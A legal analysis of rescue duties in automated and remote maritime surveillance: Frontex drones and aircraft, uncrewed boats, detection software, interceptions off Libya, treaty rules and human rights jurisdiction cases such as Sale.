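# Automated maritime surveillance and legal duties toward people at sea

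## Who watches the sea, with what machines, and what the law asks

Maritime surveillance means watching the sea for smuggling, illegal fishing, pollution, military threats and people in danger. Coast guards and navies long did most of it from ships, which could take people aboard from a sinking boat. Over the past decade, European states have shifted much of the watching to aircraft, drones and satellites. US forces use similar machines in the Caribbean, along with small uncrewed boats. In this kind of remote surveillance, the operators are elsewhere, often in another country, though people may still make every decision. The shift matters most where migrants and refugees travel in small, overcrowded boats: from Libya and Tunisia towards Italy and Malta, from Libya to Crete, from Turkey to the Greek islands, and across the Caribbean towards the United States.

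Governments and rescue groups disagree about the effect of aerial surveillance. On its *Search and rescue* web page, Frontex, the European Union's border agency, credits its planes with supporting the rescue of thousands of people in the Mediterranean each year. Sea-Watch, a German charity with its own rescue ships and planes, argues in its *Factsheet January–June 2026* (2026) that the flights enable Libyan crews to catch people and return them to detention and torture. Frontex's Fundamental Rights Officer, who monitors the agency independently from inside it, agrees with part of each view. In his *2025 Annual Report* (2026), he called the flights "critically important" for saving lives, and the passing of sightings to states accused of abusing migrants an issue "of serious concern".

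### One sighting, from sensor to outcome

On a late September morning in 2026, the remote operator of a Frontex drone with the call sign Falcon 01 read out a position south of the Italian island of Lampedusa on the emergency radio channel. Sea-Watch's plane flew there, and its crew saw about sixty people moving from a black rubber boat to a Libyan patrol boat, according to Papetti and Veresani (2026), in *Più di un miliardo per droni e aerei*, an investigation for the Italian outlet IrpiMedia. The Sea-Watch pilot said that Frontex's coordinates had made the interception possible. That is plausible, but the sighting alone doesn't prove it, because the Libyan crew could have got the position from the radio call, from officials on shore or from their own lookout.

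Most of the procedure behind such a call takes place in Warsaw. The plane or drone sends live video to the European Surveillance Room at Frontex's headquarters. In November 2023, Frontex staff explained what happens next when they met an inquiry team from the European Ombudsman, whose office handles complaints against EU bodies. A team leader runs the room with a Frontex reporting officer and experts in law enforcement and rescue from the country that asked for the flight, though one person may cover both fields. They note what they can see: the sea state, the boat's course and speed, how crowded it is, how well it floats, and whether there are life jackets.

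These details go at once to a rescue coordination centre, the national office that receives distress alerts and directs rescue. Which centre depends on where the boat is. States have divided the sea into search-and-rescue regions, and one state has agreed to coordinate rescue in each. In the central Mediterranean, those states are Italy, Malta, Libya and Tunisia. Coordinating rescue in a region does not give a state ownership of the water. For a boat in the Libyan region, Frontex alerts the Libyan centre and, it says, the three neighbouring ones as well. Frontex says it "does not cooperate with Libyan authorities in any capacity" and alerts them only because the law obliges it to.

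Someone then has to decide whether the boat is in distress, meaning that the people aboard are in grave and imminent danger and need immediate help. Frontex staff told the Ombudsman's team that only the coordination centre can declare this, and that the aircraft keeps a "monitoring posture" until the centre gives instructions. In practice the staff in Warsaw also make their own judgement, because they control the mayday relay, a radio call alerting all nearby ships to another vessel's distress. The team leader orders a relay after consulting the national experts, when there is clear evidence of a risk to life, such as fire, imminent sinking, people in the water or a boat adrift. This decision can change who comes to help, because a sighting report reaches officials, while a relay also reaches merchant crews and charities, who may be closer than any state ship.

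Frontex sets a high threshold for mayday relays. Fabrice Leggeri, then its director, wrote in a letter of April 2022 that the agency would issue them only "in extreme cases", as Human Rights Watch (2023) told the Ombudsman. Staff in Warsaw explained that on one day they had watched 90 overcrowded boats, and a relay for each would have left the coordination centres unable to tell which was most urgent. That reason is fair for a day with 90 boats but much weaker for a day with two. Relays appear to be neither rare nor routine. In slides for a European contact group on rescue, Frontex (2026) counted 851 rescue-related sightings and 222 mayday relays in 2025. So at most about a quarter of that year's sightings led to a relay, and probably fewer, since a crew may send more than one relay for the same boat. In the first months of 2026 there were 195 sightings and 60 relays.

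Sea-Watch's planes documented 44 boats in distress in the first half of 2026. Charity ships, the Italian authorities and merchant vessels rescued the people from 24 of them. Another 17 were intercepted, mostly by Libyan forces. In one of those 17 cases, the Tunisian National Guard took 28 people and a charity picked up the remaining ten. Sea-Watch does not know what happened to the other three boats. These figures cover only the boats that one organisation's planes found, so the proportions may not hold for the whole route.

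Help can also come too late. On the evening of 30 March 2026, a Frontex aircraft sent two mayday relays about a rubber boat carrying some 70 people. Sea-Watch's ship Aurora called the aircraft several times for more information but got no reply, then searched the position in worsening weather and found no one. More than 24 hours later, an Italian coastguard vessel reached a rubber boat north of Libya; 58 people survived and 19 died. Sea-Watch concludes that it was the same boat, largely because the survivors said they had left on 30 March. This is a reasonable inference, but only the flight records and radio logs could confirm it.

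### What the machines do, and what people still decide

Journalists, campaigners and officials use "automated" for four different things. The most common is a small crewed plane with cameras and radar that streams video to a control room, and it is not automated at all. Of the fifteen aircraft Frontex listed in May 2026 for the Mediterranean and Cabo Verde, twelve were of this kind, although one posting was still unconfirmed.

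The other three were drones flown by pilots on the ground, at Lampedusa, in Malta and at Tympaki on Crete. The Heron drone in Malta, operated by an Airbus subsidiary, began work in the summer of 2021 and can stay out longer and closer to the Libyan coast than a crewed plane, according to the research group Liminal. The drone on Crete scans the 350 kilometres of sea between the island and Libya, and its sensors can detect activity below a boat's deck, the Associated Press reported in a story that Newsday (2026) carried.

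An uncrewed surface vessel is a boat with nobody aboard, steered remotely or by software. The US Navy began sending sail-driven ones with cameras and radar into the Caribbean in 2023. They can stay at sea for months and get much closer to a boat than a plane can, but they have no crew to throw a line or pull a swimmer out.

Automated detection is software that flags boats or people in sensor data before a human looks. It can run on video from a crewed plane as easily as from a drone, so you can't tell from the type of aircraft whether software is choosing what the operator sees. The software's mistakes are hard to notice, because an officer may never learn of a boat that it misses. It is difficult for outsiders to tell how much automated detection Frontex uses. Liminal complained that few public documents specify what even the Malta drone can detect, or how.

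Satellites pass at fixed times, may miss small boats, and deliver images about three hours later. Frontex staff in Warsaw told the Ombudsman's team that this made satellites useless for following boats in real time. Some Frontex aircraft can locate a satellite phone by its signal, which helps in bad weather.

People still make most of the decisions in the documented cases. In the Warsaw procedure, someone judges what the video shows, someone orders or withholds the mayday relay, an officer in a national centre declares distress, and a ship's captain changes course. Most of the legal problems come from the distance between these people and the boat, and would remain even if every aircraft had a full crew and no software.

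### The actors

Frontex plans flights, leases aircraft and runs the surveillance room, but it cannot coordinate rescues. National coast guards do that, and they own most of the ships. In joint operations, which have a defined area and a host country, Frontex also helps pay for national vessels and sends officers to work on them. Farther out, over what it calls the pre-frontier area, it uses only aircraft.

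On the southern shore, the main forces are Libya's coastguard and its General Administration for Coastal Security, and Tunisia's navy and National Guard. All of them have received European money. The European Commission's *EU support to the Maritime Domain* (2026) lists 25 boats supplied or refitted for Libya since 2023, more than 200 trained officers, and a coordination centre in Tripoli made of mobile containers. Tunisia declared its own search-and-rescue region only in June 2024. Libyan forces intercepted 27,000 people at sea in 2025, up from 21,800 the year before, according to UN migration agency figures in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Search and rescue operations in the Central Mediterranean and fundamental rights* (2026).

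In the Caribbean, the US Coast Guard rescues people and also interdicts boats, meaning it stops them from completing their journey. It usually returns the migrants it stops to the country they left or to their home country. US Southern Command, the military headquarters for Central and South America and the Caribbean, has long run aerial detection of suspected drug boats. Since September 2025, US forces have also carried out lethal strikes on such boats.

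Civilian rescue groups also watch the sea. Sea-Watch's planes flew 76 missions in the first half of 2026. The groups' relations with the states are poor. Italy detained charity vessels five times in those six months, mainly because crews refused to deal with Libyan authorities, while Italian courts suspended at least five detentions. Even so, the groups told the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights that they now receive more alerts from Frontex than before.

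### How the ships left and the aircraft stayed

State rescue peaked with Mare Nostrum, an Italian naval operation that ran for a year from October 2013. It rescued over 150,000 people at a cost of €9 million a month (Moreno-Lax and Wolff 2026, in *Saving Lives at Sea*). Frontex's smaller Operation Triton followed, closer to the Italian coast. In 2015 the EU launched a naval mission against smugglers, later named Operation Sophia, whose ships worked off Libya and rescued people they found. Italy objected to taking in everyone the ships rescued, and in March 2019 EU governments withdrew the ships but kept the aircraft. Operation Irini replaced Sophia in 2020, with the UN arms embargo on Libya as its main task. Sea-Watch reports that Irini now operates only aircraft on the central Mediterranean migration route.

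Officials and critics disagree about why governments did this. Moreno-Lax and Wolff argue that governments wanted to avoid contact with migrants and the rescue obligations that contact brings. *When Aerial Surveillance Becomes the Sine Qua Non for Interceptions at Sea* (2024) traces the move to less direct methods to a 2012 judgment against Italy for taking people to Libya on its own ships. Many officials said instead that rescue ships encourage departures. Moreno-Lax and Wolff answer that departures from Libya and Tunisia more than doubled during the pandemic, when nearly all rescue operations had stopped. Governments also had a practical motive that critics tend to overlook. A plane covers far more sea than a ship, and the central Mediterranean is about the size of Spain.

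The withdrawal is only partial. Campaigners calculated in FragDenStaat's *Defund Frontex, Build a European Search and Rescue Programme* (2021) that Frontex had spent €100 million on its own aerial capacity since 2015 and nothing on ships, but that comparison leaves out the national vessels Frontex helps to fund. A reporter aboard a patrol ship off Crete for Euronews' *On board with Frontex* (2026) found ships and drones working together. According to the trade site Unmanned Airspace, Frontex and the Italian Coast Guard also tested two drones from a patrol vessel in the central Mediterranean from May to July 2026, flying them for 150 hours over 19 days at sea. Because these drones fly from a ship, the crew that spots a boat can also reach it.

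Frontex already flies extensively and plans to fly more. Frontex (2026) announced that by 22 May 2026 its aircraft had completed 1,000 missions for the year in support of eight countries, with more than 5,060 flight hours and around 7,900 detections. "Detection" is a broad term here, as the thousandth mission, off Cabo Verde, produced 73 contacts and nothing suspicious. In the slides from the same week, Frontex attributed 162 missions and about 1,060 hours that year to search and rescue, roughly a fifth of the flying time. The remaining hours are also relevant to rescue, because a plane can look for people in trouble without finding any, but most of the flying served other purposes or met no emergency.

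### Three duties

Every state must require the captains of its ships to help anyone in danger of being lost at sea, whoever they are, and coastal states must also run rescue services. A rescue ends only when survivors reach a place of safety, where their lives are no longer in danger and they can meet their basic needs. People disagree about when the duty begins. Among the roughly fifty people whom Moreno-Lax and Wolff interviewed, some regarded any unseaworthy boat as already in distress, while an EU agency representative would send a mayday only once people were in the water. The 1979 search-and-rescue convention sets the threshold at "reasonable certainty" of grave and imminent danger, and under that wording it is too late to wait until people are in the water. It is harder to say what the duty requires of a drone pilot, who commands no ship, and the answer depends on the detailed treaty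 wording.

Non-refoulement is the rule against returning a person to a place of persecution, torture or similar serious harm. It applies to a pushback, in which a state's own officers force people back across a border without examining their claims. It is harder to apply to a pullback, because the country of departure intercepts and returns people itself, often with another state's boats, money or coordinates. Libya is the main example. In May 2025 the European Court of Human Rights considered a case against Italy, whose coordination centre in Rome had let a Libyan ship take over a rescue. The court declared the case inadmissible because Italy did not control the Libyan crew. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights notes that in February 2026 two UN human rights bodies called for a halt to interceptions and returns in Libya. Some officials would keep rescue and asylum law entirely separate.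 A retired Maltese officer told Moreno-Lax and Wolff that Libya was a safe country for the purposes of rescue, whatever happened to people afterwards.

States must also investigate and account for deaths and abuse. European human rights law derives this duty from the right to life and the ban on torture. When people die or suffer serious ill-treatment and the authorities may be involved, the state must hold a prompt, independent inquiry capable of identifying those responsible. The law of the sea also requires inquiries into fatal accidents, but mainly for ships that fly a state's flag, and a rubber boat from Libya flies none. Remote surveillance should make the duty easier to meet because it produces video, positions and times, but investigators do not always get this material. Frontex's Fundamental Rights Officer opened 47 investigations in 2025, covering land borders as well as the sea,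 and closed 42. He confirmed violations in seven and thought them likely in 21 more. In his annual report he complained of limited cooperation from national authorities. In 2023 his staff had told the Ombudsman's team that some member states, citing data protection, keep body-camera recordings for only fifteen days.

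## Treaty law: who must rescue when the observer has no ship or no crew

Three treaties assign duties of rescue at sea: the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS, 1982), the Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS, 1974) and the search-and-rescue convention (SAR Convention, 1979). Their drafters assumed that whoever came across people in danger would be aboard a ship and could pull them out of the water. Whether the duties apply to a drone pilot or a boat with no crew depends on the treaties' exact wording.

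| Rule | Who owes the duty | What triggers it | What excuses inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNCLOS, Article 98(1) | The flag state, which must impose the duty on its ships' masters | A ship finds someone in danger of being lost, or its master hears of people in distress | Serious danger to the ship, crew or passengers; if the master must travel to the scene, also the limits of what anyone can reasonably expect of him |
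| SOLAS, chapter V, regulation 33 | The master | A signal "from any source" that people are in distress | Inability, or special circumstances that make going unreasonable or unnecessary; the master must log the reason |
| UNCLOS, Article 98(2); SOLAS, chapter V, regulation 7 | The coastal state, which must promote and arrange a rescue service | Nothing in particular; the duty is constant | Under SOLAS, the state need only provide what it considers practicable and necessary |
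| SAR Convention, paragraph 2.1.1 | A state's rescue authorities | Information that someone is, or appears to be, in distress | None in the text |
| SAR Convention, paragraph 4.2.3 | "Any authority or element of the search and rescue service" | Reason to believe that people are in an emergency | None in the text |
| SOLAS, chapter V, regulation 33(1-1) | Mainly the state responsible for the search-and-rescue region | A ship has taken survivors aboard | None, though the state has until landing them is "reasonably practicable" |

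The flag state is the country whose flag the ship flies, and a captain usually meets Article 98 through that country's own law. In Britain, according to the Cranston Inquiry's *Legal Framework* (2025), a master who ignores the SOLAS duty can go to prison for up to two years. (Britain set up the inquiry after a small boat sank in the Channel in November 2021.)

In Article 98, the reasonableness limit applies only to the duty to travel to a rescue, so it does not excuse a master who has people in the water in front of him. Distance can be an excuse, depending on where other ships are. Halog's *(No) Help in Sight?*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center, gives the example of a master several days away when other ships are much closer. He cannot reasonably be expected to go, but that might change if his were the only ship available.

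The SAR Convention sets lower thresholds than Frontex's practice in Warsaw might suggest. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, rewrote most of the convention's annex in its *Amendments to the International Convention on maritime search and rescue* (1998). Under that text, the person who reports needs only a reason to believe that there is an emergency. The rescue coordination centre then decides how serious it is. It should declare distress when it has positive information of danger or when a boat's condition makes distress likely. Frontex staff are therefore right that the centre classifies the emergency, but the duty to report applies before it does so. So does a national rescue authority's duty to take "urgent steps" when people appear to be in distress.

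### Is it a ship, and who is its master?

Planes and drones are not ships, so Article 98(1) and regulation 33 do not bind their pilots. The closest rule is in Annex 12 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. A pilot who sees a vessel in distress must keep it in sight, report its position and follow the rescue centre's instructions, unless doing so is unreasonable or unnecessary. This is roughly what Frontex aircraft do. However, the Chicago Convention does not cover state aircraft, which include those on military, customs and police service, and whether a leased plane on border patrol is one could be argued either way.

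The SAR Convention covers aircraft through its definitions. A rescue service includes "distress monitoring" and cooperating aircraft, and a rescue facility includes any mobile resource in use for a search. A state that has accepted a search-and-rescue region must use its rescue units and "other available facilities", which can include drones, to help people there. This duty falls on the state, and the pilot has no personal duty under the convention.

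It is less clear whether uncrewed boats are ships, because UNCLOS does not define the term, but they seem to qualify. One argument against including them is that Article 94 requires every ship to be in the charge of a master and officers with proper qualifications, so a boat with nobody aboard is only equipment. But Article 94 regulates how states must run their ships and does not define what a ship is. A freighter whose crew has taken to the lifeboats is still a ship. Governments also have a selfish reason to accept that uncrewed boats are ships, since otherwise they could not easily claim freedom of navigation for them. A navy that claims this freedom for its drone when a coastal state objects would be inconsistent if it denied that the drone was a ship when someone was drowning nearby.

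Article 98 also applies when the owner is a military. Heidar, a judge at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, teaches that the duty covers every part of the sea and all vessels, including warships. The United States has not joined UNCLOS, but it is a party to the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, whose rescue article Halog describes as nearly identical. Halog also treats the duty as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The SOLAS rule is narrower, because chapter V exempts warships and other government ships on non-commercial service. So the older, vaguer rule applies to the sail-driven boats that the US Navy sends into the Caribbean.

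The treaties assume a master who can abandon the voyage to go to a rescue and who answers for that choice. On an uncrewed boat, the person who best fits that role is whoever has the power to break off the mission, even if that person isn't looking at the screen. The remote operator has the camera picture and the controls, but an operator who needs a watch supervisor's permission to change course is closer to a helmsman. As a result, the person who sees the emergency may be in a different room from the person with the duty to respond, or work for a different organisation if a contractor runs the boat. A state can solve this problem by naming one responsible person for each mission, and it has little excuse for not doing so.

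### Relaying, standing by, dropping a raft

Halog distinguishes the duty to render assistance in Article 98(1) from the duty to proceed to the rescue. He reads the first as contributing to a rescue in a general way, and the second as saving people from immediate danger, which includes getting them aboard, giving them food, water and medical care, and taking them to a place of safety. On this reading, an observer that relays an alert, stays nearby or drops a raft is rendering assistance. But Halog also argues that a master must use every suitable means available, so a ship that could take people aboard must do more than send a radio message.

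The law supports the three forms of help to very different degrees, and relaying has the most support. Besides the duty to tell the rescue centre, there is a duty under the international Radio Regulations. A ship or aircraft station that learns of a distress, including by seeing it, must relay the alert if the people in danger cannot call for themselves and the person in charge of the station considers further help necessary. A migrant boat with one satellite phone, or none, will often meet the first condition. The rule still leaves room for judgement, and Frontex relies on this for its high threshold for mayday relays. But it is difficult to see how an observer could judge that people clinging to a hull need no further help.

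The aviation rule is the clearest authority for a duty to stand by, though it does not cover state aircraft. No comparable rule sets how long an uncrewed boat must stay. A duty to drop a raft has the weakest legal basis. The SAR Convention mentions packages of survival equipment for dropping to survivors, but only to recommend markings that show their contents. It requires states to give each designated rescue unit equipment suited to its task, so a state that classes its drone as a surveillance aircraft instead need not equip it with a raft.

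Halog rejects the view of some scholars that a vessel without a crew should face a lower standard because nobody can reasonably expect it to carry out a rescue. He argues that designers can build uncrewed ships that give substantial help and even carry out rescues. A duty to rescue would be meaningless if a state could avoid it by building ships that cannot rescue, so the duty must include reasonable preparation. For an uncrewed ship, he has in mind equipment that lets people climb aboard, and an emergency space with food, water and basic medical supplies. Only care by trained medical staff is impossible without a crew. He says the real obstacle is cost, and he endorses Mandrioli's view that savings alone cannot justify less protection for human life.

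This is persuasive for a cargo ship, but much less so for a sail-driven boat a few metres long, which no designer could fit out for sixty passengers. The law has never required a small yacht to carry sixty people either. Reasonable preparation for such craft would mean a radio, a light, a loudspeaker, perhaps some flotation, and a plan for getting a larger ship to the scene.

The stronger objection to watching without ships concerns the fleet as a whole. Under SOLAS regulation 7, a state must so far as possible provide adequate means of "locating and rescuing" people in distress around its coasts. Aircraft and uncrewed boats can locate people but mostly cannot rescue them, so a government that kept its aircraft and withdrew every ship would meet only half of the rule. It would argue that the rule allows for what it considers practicable, that coast guards still have ships, and that merchant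 vessels are part of the system. Since states have left themselves so much discretion, a court would probably find a breach only in an extreme case. But the wording is a fair standard for judging policy, and by that standard better surveillance does not make up for having fewer ships.

### IMO's code for autonomous ships

IMO members have answered some of these questions for a limited class of ships. In May 2026 they adopted a safety code for ships that can operate, to varying degrees, without human interaction. Chapter 21 of the code covers search and rescue, and the full text is in an annex to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). Marine Link's *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities* (2025) reported that delegates at the previous year's session had decided that uncrewed ships should be able to help people in distress.

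Under that chapter, the master should comply with the SOLAS duty to assist, and the ship and its remote operations centre should have a ship-specific plan for doing so. People should be able to use the rescue equipment safely with no crew present. Anyone the ship takes aboard should have safe accommodation until they reach a place of safety, as well as information and a way of talking to the remote centre. Halog, writing while the text was still a draft, concluded that IMO did not intend to lower the standard for ships without crews. The final text supports this conclusion, because it turns the points about equipment and accommodation into requirements. The draft had listed them as "expected performances", meaning ways of meeting a requirement.

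Under the code, every such ship should have one human master at any given time, on board or ashore, who remains responsible whatever the software is doing. A remote operator is a separate role, though a qualified person could presumably hold both. According to the main volume of IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session*, the committee agreed that it did not yet need separate provisions on how a master may delegate tasks. One delegation had stressed that the code must be consistent with UNCLOS on the duties of masters and flag states, and had raised the possibility of strict liability for highly autonomous ships.

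Another chapter provides that if there are "crew or persons on board", the master should be physically on board too. Taken literally, this means a master would need to join an uncrewed ship at sea once it had rescued anyone, although the rescue chapter assumes that survivors will be talking to someone ashore. The drafters were probably thinking of maintenance staff and part-crewed voyages, but they wrote no exception for survivors.

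The code matters less for surveillance than it first appears to, partly because it is not binding. It took effect for voluntary use on 1 July 2026. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives 1 July 2030 as the latest expected date for adopting a mandatory version, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, governments are supposed to collect experience with the code under a framework that does not exist yet. The committee's working group ran out of time to discuss a draft in May, so the committee invited proposals for its December session. When a flag state approves a ship, it can waive individual chapters, including the one on rescue, depending on how the owner plans to use the vessel.

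The code's scope is a bigger limit. It covers cargo ships on international voyages, which under SOLAS include most large vessels that are not passenger ships, and IMO only invites governments to apply it, as far as practicable, to those under 500 gross tonnage. It excludes warships and other ships that governments own or operate only for non-commercial service. An uncrewed patrol boat falls outside the code because of both its size and its ownership. IMO members' most detailed expectations about rescue therefore do not apply to the uncrewed craft that governments use to look for small boats.

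### When software sees the boat first

If detection software marks a small boat on a video feed and nobody looks at the mark for twenty minutes, it is unclear whether the state knew about the boat during that time. Legal scholars have hardly discussed this question, and the treaties predate it, so the answer has to come from the treaty wording that triggers the duty to rescue.

Some of that wording suggests that a mark on a screen is only raw data until a person interprets it. A master must be "informed" of people's need, and an authority must have "reason to believe" that there is an emergency. Other wording suggests that arrival is enough, just as an office has received a letter even if no one has opened it. SOLAS refers to a master "receiving a signal from any source", and the SAR Convention to authorities "receiving information". Nor does a person have to send the alert. A distress beacon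 can float free of a sinking ship and transmit automatically, and a rescue centre could not defend ignoring it on the ground that no one had pressed a button. The SAR Convention requires states to be able to receive alerts from such equipment around the clock.

A beacon exists to signal distress, but most detection software reports only the presence of a boat, which is not in itself an emergency. A mark meaning "people in water" gives reason to believe that people are in danger, but one meaning "small vessel" does not, except perhaps on a route where nearly every small vessel is overloaded. Halog notes that the traditional test for danger is whether an experienced sailor would have reasonable grounds to expect people to lose their lives. The test is objective, based on what a competent observer would conclude from the situation, so a state can hardly improve its legal position by arranging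 for no such observer to look.

The most workable answer is that an unreviewed detection triggers a duty to look promptly, and that any duty to report or assist depends on what a competent person would then have seen. This fits the SAR Convention's grading of emergencies, under which a rescue centre must make inquiries when a vessel's safety is uncertain. Opening a video feed is an inquiry that takes very little effort. This approach also avoids treating every false alarm as a distress call, which would overwhelm the centres. However, the convention's own examples of uncertainty are people reported missing and ships that are overdue or have missed a position report, and nobody reports a rubber boat from Libya as overdue. A government could therefore argue that an unreviewed detection fits none of the listed cases, and no court ruling appears to settle the point.

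IMO's code does not close the gap. Under the code, a ship's master should receive alerts at all times, but an autonomous ship is expected to have only the situational awareness needed for safe navigation. Software that classified a dinghy as an obstacle and steered around it could therefore satisfy the navigation chapter. The ship's systems should, however, log their automated decisions in enough detail to reconstruct events, keep the data for at least 30 days, and make it available to investigators on request.

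### Frontex's duty to inform, and the reply

Frontex's claim that the law obliges it to alert the Libyan rescue centre has real support. Paragraph 4.2.3 of the SAR Convention requires information to be sent as soon as possible to the coordination centre "concerned", and for a boat in the Libyan region that plainly includes Libya's. The convention contains no exception for a centre that the observer distrusts. SOLAS also puts the main responsibility for landing survivors on the state in charge of the region. A 2014 EU regulation on joint sea operations under Frontex coordination similarly requires the responsible centre to be told. In practice, a Libyan patrol boat may also be the only vessel close enough to prevent a drowning. An agency that withheld the position because it wrongly believed other rescuers were coming would have to answer for any deaths.

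Critics reply that paragraph 1.3.2 defines rescue as an operation to retrieve people, provide for their initial needs and "deliver them to a place of safety". If people are taken from the water to a detention centre where guards abuse them, nobody has rescued them in the convention's sense, and an alert that predictably leads there does not start a rescue. An Italian court in Agrigento, in a case about the rescue ship *Cap Anamur*, held that the duty of assistance is so fundamental that states cannot set it aside even by bilateral treaty, according to Halog. By the same logic, agreements dividing responsibility for areas of sea shouldn't deprive the duty of its effect either.

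Under the definition, a rescue is not complete when the Libyan centre answers the call. That does not show that the call was unlawful, because telling a centre and completing a rescue are different duties, usually owed by different people. If an observer is prohibited from helping to return people to torture, that prohibition has to come from non-refoulement, not from the rescue treaties.

The weak point in Frontex's position is the idea that alerting rescue centres is enough. The SAR Convention requires urgent steps from the authorities of any state that learns of apparent distress, not only the state responsible for the search and rescue region. When Frontex alerts Rome and Valletta along with Tripoli, as it says it does, Italy and Malta acquire that duty too. They usually reply that Libya is responsible. Under IMO's 2004 guidelines on people rescued at sea, however, the first centre to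 learn of a case stays responsible until the competent one takes over. The guidelines also advise against landing asylum seekers where they would face persecution. A government can depart from the guidelines without breaching a treaty.

The convention also has no procedure for deciding that a centre has failed, and no one has the power to take a region away from a state. It requires each centre to have trained staff with a working knowledge of English on duty around the clock. If the responsible centre cannot coordinate a rescue, the vessels and aircraft at the scene should agree on a coordinator among themselves. The 2014 EU regulation adds a partial remedy by requiring patrols that get no answer from a non-EU centre to contact the host country's centre. But it was written for joint operations, and it is doubtful that it covers Frontex's own flights farther out.

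Relying on paragraph 4.2.3 also has a drawback for Frontex. The duty there falls on "any authority or element" of the rescue service. If Frontex counts as part of that service, it can less easily maintain that it only watches borders and that others are responsible for rescue. Its lawyers could reply that "any authority" stands alone and covers every public body. The grammar allows that reading, but it is less natural because the rest of the convention is about rescue services.

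### A capsized dinghy, 40 nautical miles from help

Suppose a European coast guard is steering an uncrewed boat, about seven metres long, from a room on shore. The boat is on the high seas inside the Libyan search-and-rescue region and has a camera, a radio and a loudspeaker but no raft. The nearest ship is a freighter 40 nautical miles away, which would take two and a half hours to arrive at 16 knots.

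At minute 0, the software marks an object with heat sources around it, but nobody has looked at it. Under the strict reading, no one has any duty yet, but under the reading argued above, the coast guard must look immediately, and every minute of delay counts against it.

At minute 4, the operator opens the picture and sees an upturned hull with perhaps twenty people holding on to it, so it is now clear that the operator knows of the emergency. The coast guard is an authority with reason to believe that there is an emergency, so it must send all the information it has to the responsible centre as soon as possible. If the uncrewed boat is legally a ship, its master must also render assistance by approaching carefully, since a hull or propeller can injure swimmers, and using the loudspeaker to tell people that help is coming. Because the boat carries no crew or passengers, only danger to the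 boat itself could excuse holding back. If the operator needs a supervisor's permission to leave the patrol route, it is legally unclear which of them is in breach while they discuss it.

By minute 6 the Libyan centre has the position. It must evaluate the report immediately, and people in the water beside a capsized boat are in distress under any definition. It must then start its rescue plan, look for vessels and aircraft and, if it lacks them, ask neighbouring centres for help, which they must give. If Tripoli doesn't answer, Italy or Malta should take over under the 2004 guidelines and, on the better reading of the convention, must at least take urgent steps. No treaty says how long a centre can leave calls unanswered before it counts as having failed to respond, though ten minutes would be enough for most sailors.

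At minute 10, the coast guard ought to send a mayday relay. The people on the hull can't call for themselves, and further help is obviously necessary, so the Radio Regulations leave the person in charge little room to decide otherwise. The freighter's master now has a signal from "any source" and must go with all speed. Two and a half hours is a nuisance to a shipping company, but it is far shorter than the detour of several days that Halog thinks a master may refuse. If he stays on course anyway, he must record why and inform the rescue service. If the coast guard had called only the Libyan centre, and that centre had told no one else, the freighter's master would have had no duty to help because he wouldn't have known about the emergency.

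The law offers the least help from minute 15 to minute 165, while the freighter is on its way. The uncrewed boat should stay, because people drift and the freighter needs an up-to-date position. But if the software marks a second boat ten miles off, no article settles whether the operator should keep the uncrewed boat where it is or send it there. Sending the uncrewed boat out without a raft breaches no clear rule, although on Halog's view of preparation the flag state may have breached one. Some of the people on the hull may die in these two and a half hours without anyone having broken a treaty.

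At minute 165 the freighter arrives and takes the survivors aboard. Its master must treat them humanely, and Libya, the state responsible for the region, has the main duty to arrange a place of safety. The Libyan centre is the competent authority, and if it directs the master to Tripoli, which may not be safe, the rescue treaties give him no procedure for contesting the order.

In a variant of this case, a Libyan patrol boat reaches the dinghy first, at minute 90, and takes everyone back to Libya. The coast guard reported promptly to the right centre, sent the relay and kept its boat at the scene, so it did nearly everything the three rescue treaties could require. If the people are taken from the quay to a detention centre, the operation was not a rescue as the SAR Convention defines one, and Libya is the state that failed to complete one. Whether the coast guard shares responsibility for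 having supplied the position depends on whether the people were within its jurisdiction, and the rescue treaties contain no test for that.

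## Legal scholarship and rulings: does control from a distance bind a state?

Human rights treaties oblige a state to protect only some people. Under Article 1 of the European Convention on Human Rights, member states owe the Convention's rights to "everyone within their jurisdiction", and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, its UN counterpart, has a similar limit. This rarely causes trouble on land, because courts presume that a state has jurisdiction over everyone in its territory, but no such presumption applies on the high seas. Someone whom a Libyan crew has taken back to a detention centre must prove a link with the European state they are suing before the European Court of Human Rights will ask whether Libya was safe and what officials knew. Most cases about returns at sea therefore depend on jurisdiction, and people with strong evidence of torture can lose because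 they fail to establish it.

In most of international law, "jurisdiction" means a state's right to make and enforce rules. Human rights lawyers use the word for the power that officials exercise over people, whether or not they had any right to exercise it (Papachristodoulou 2024, *The Exercise of State Power over Migrants at Sea*). Courts disagree about how close the officials have to be.

### *Sale* and *Hirsi*

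In September 1991 the Haitian army overthrew the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, and tens of thousands of Haitians left by boat. At first the US Coast Guard interviewed the people it stopped to see who might have a claim to asylum. In May 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered it to return them to Haiti without interviews, and President Clinton kept the order. The US Supreme Court upheld the policy by eight votes to one in *Sale v. Haitian Centers Council* (1993).

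In *Sale*, the Haitians were on Coast Guard cutters and so plainly under United States control, but the court decided the case on geography. Article 33 of the Refugee Convention forbids a state to "return ('refouler')" a refugee to persecution, and Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, concluded that this did not apply outside a state's borders. He relied partly on the article's second paragraph, which withdraws protection from a refugee who endangers "the country in which he is". Someone on the high seas is in no country, so if the article applied there, a dangerous person at sea would be better protected than one on land. He also took the French verb to mean turning people away at a border, not transporting them. Stevens conceded that gathering up refugees and returning them "may even violate the spirit of Article 33". Justice Blackmun dissented, pointing out that the treaty forbids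 return "in any manner whatsoever". The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights later rejected the majority's reading too, but *Sale* is still the law in the United States.

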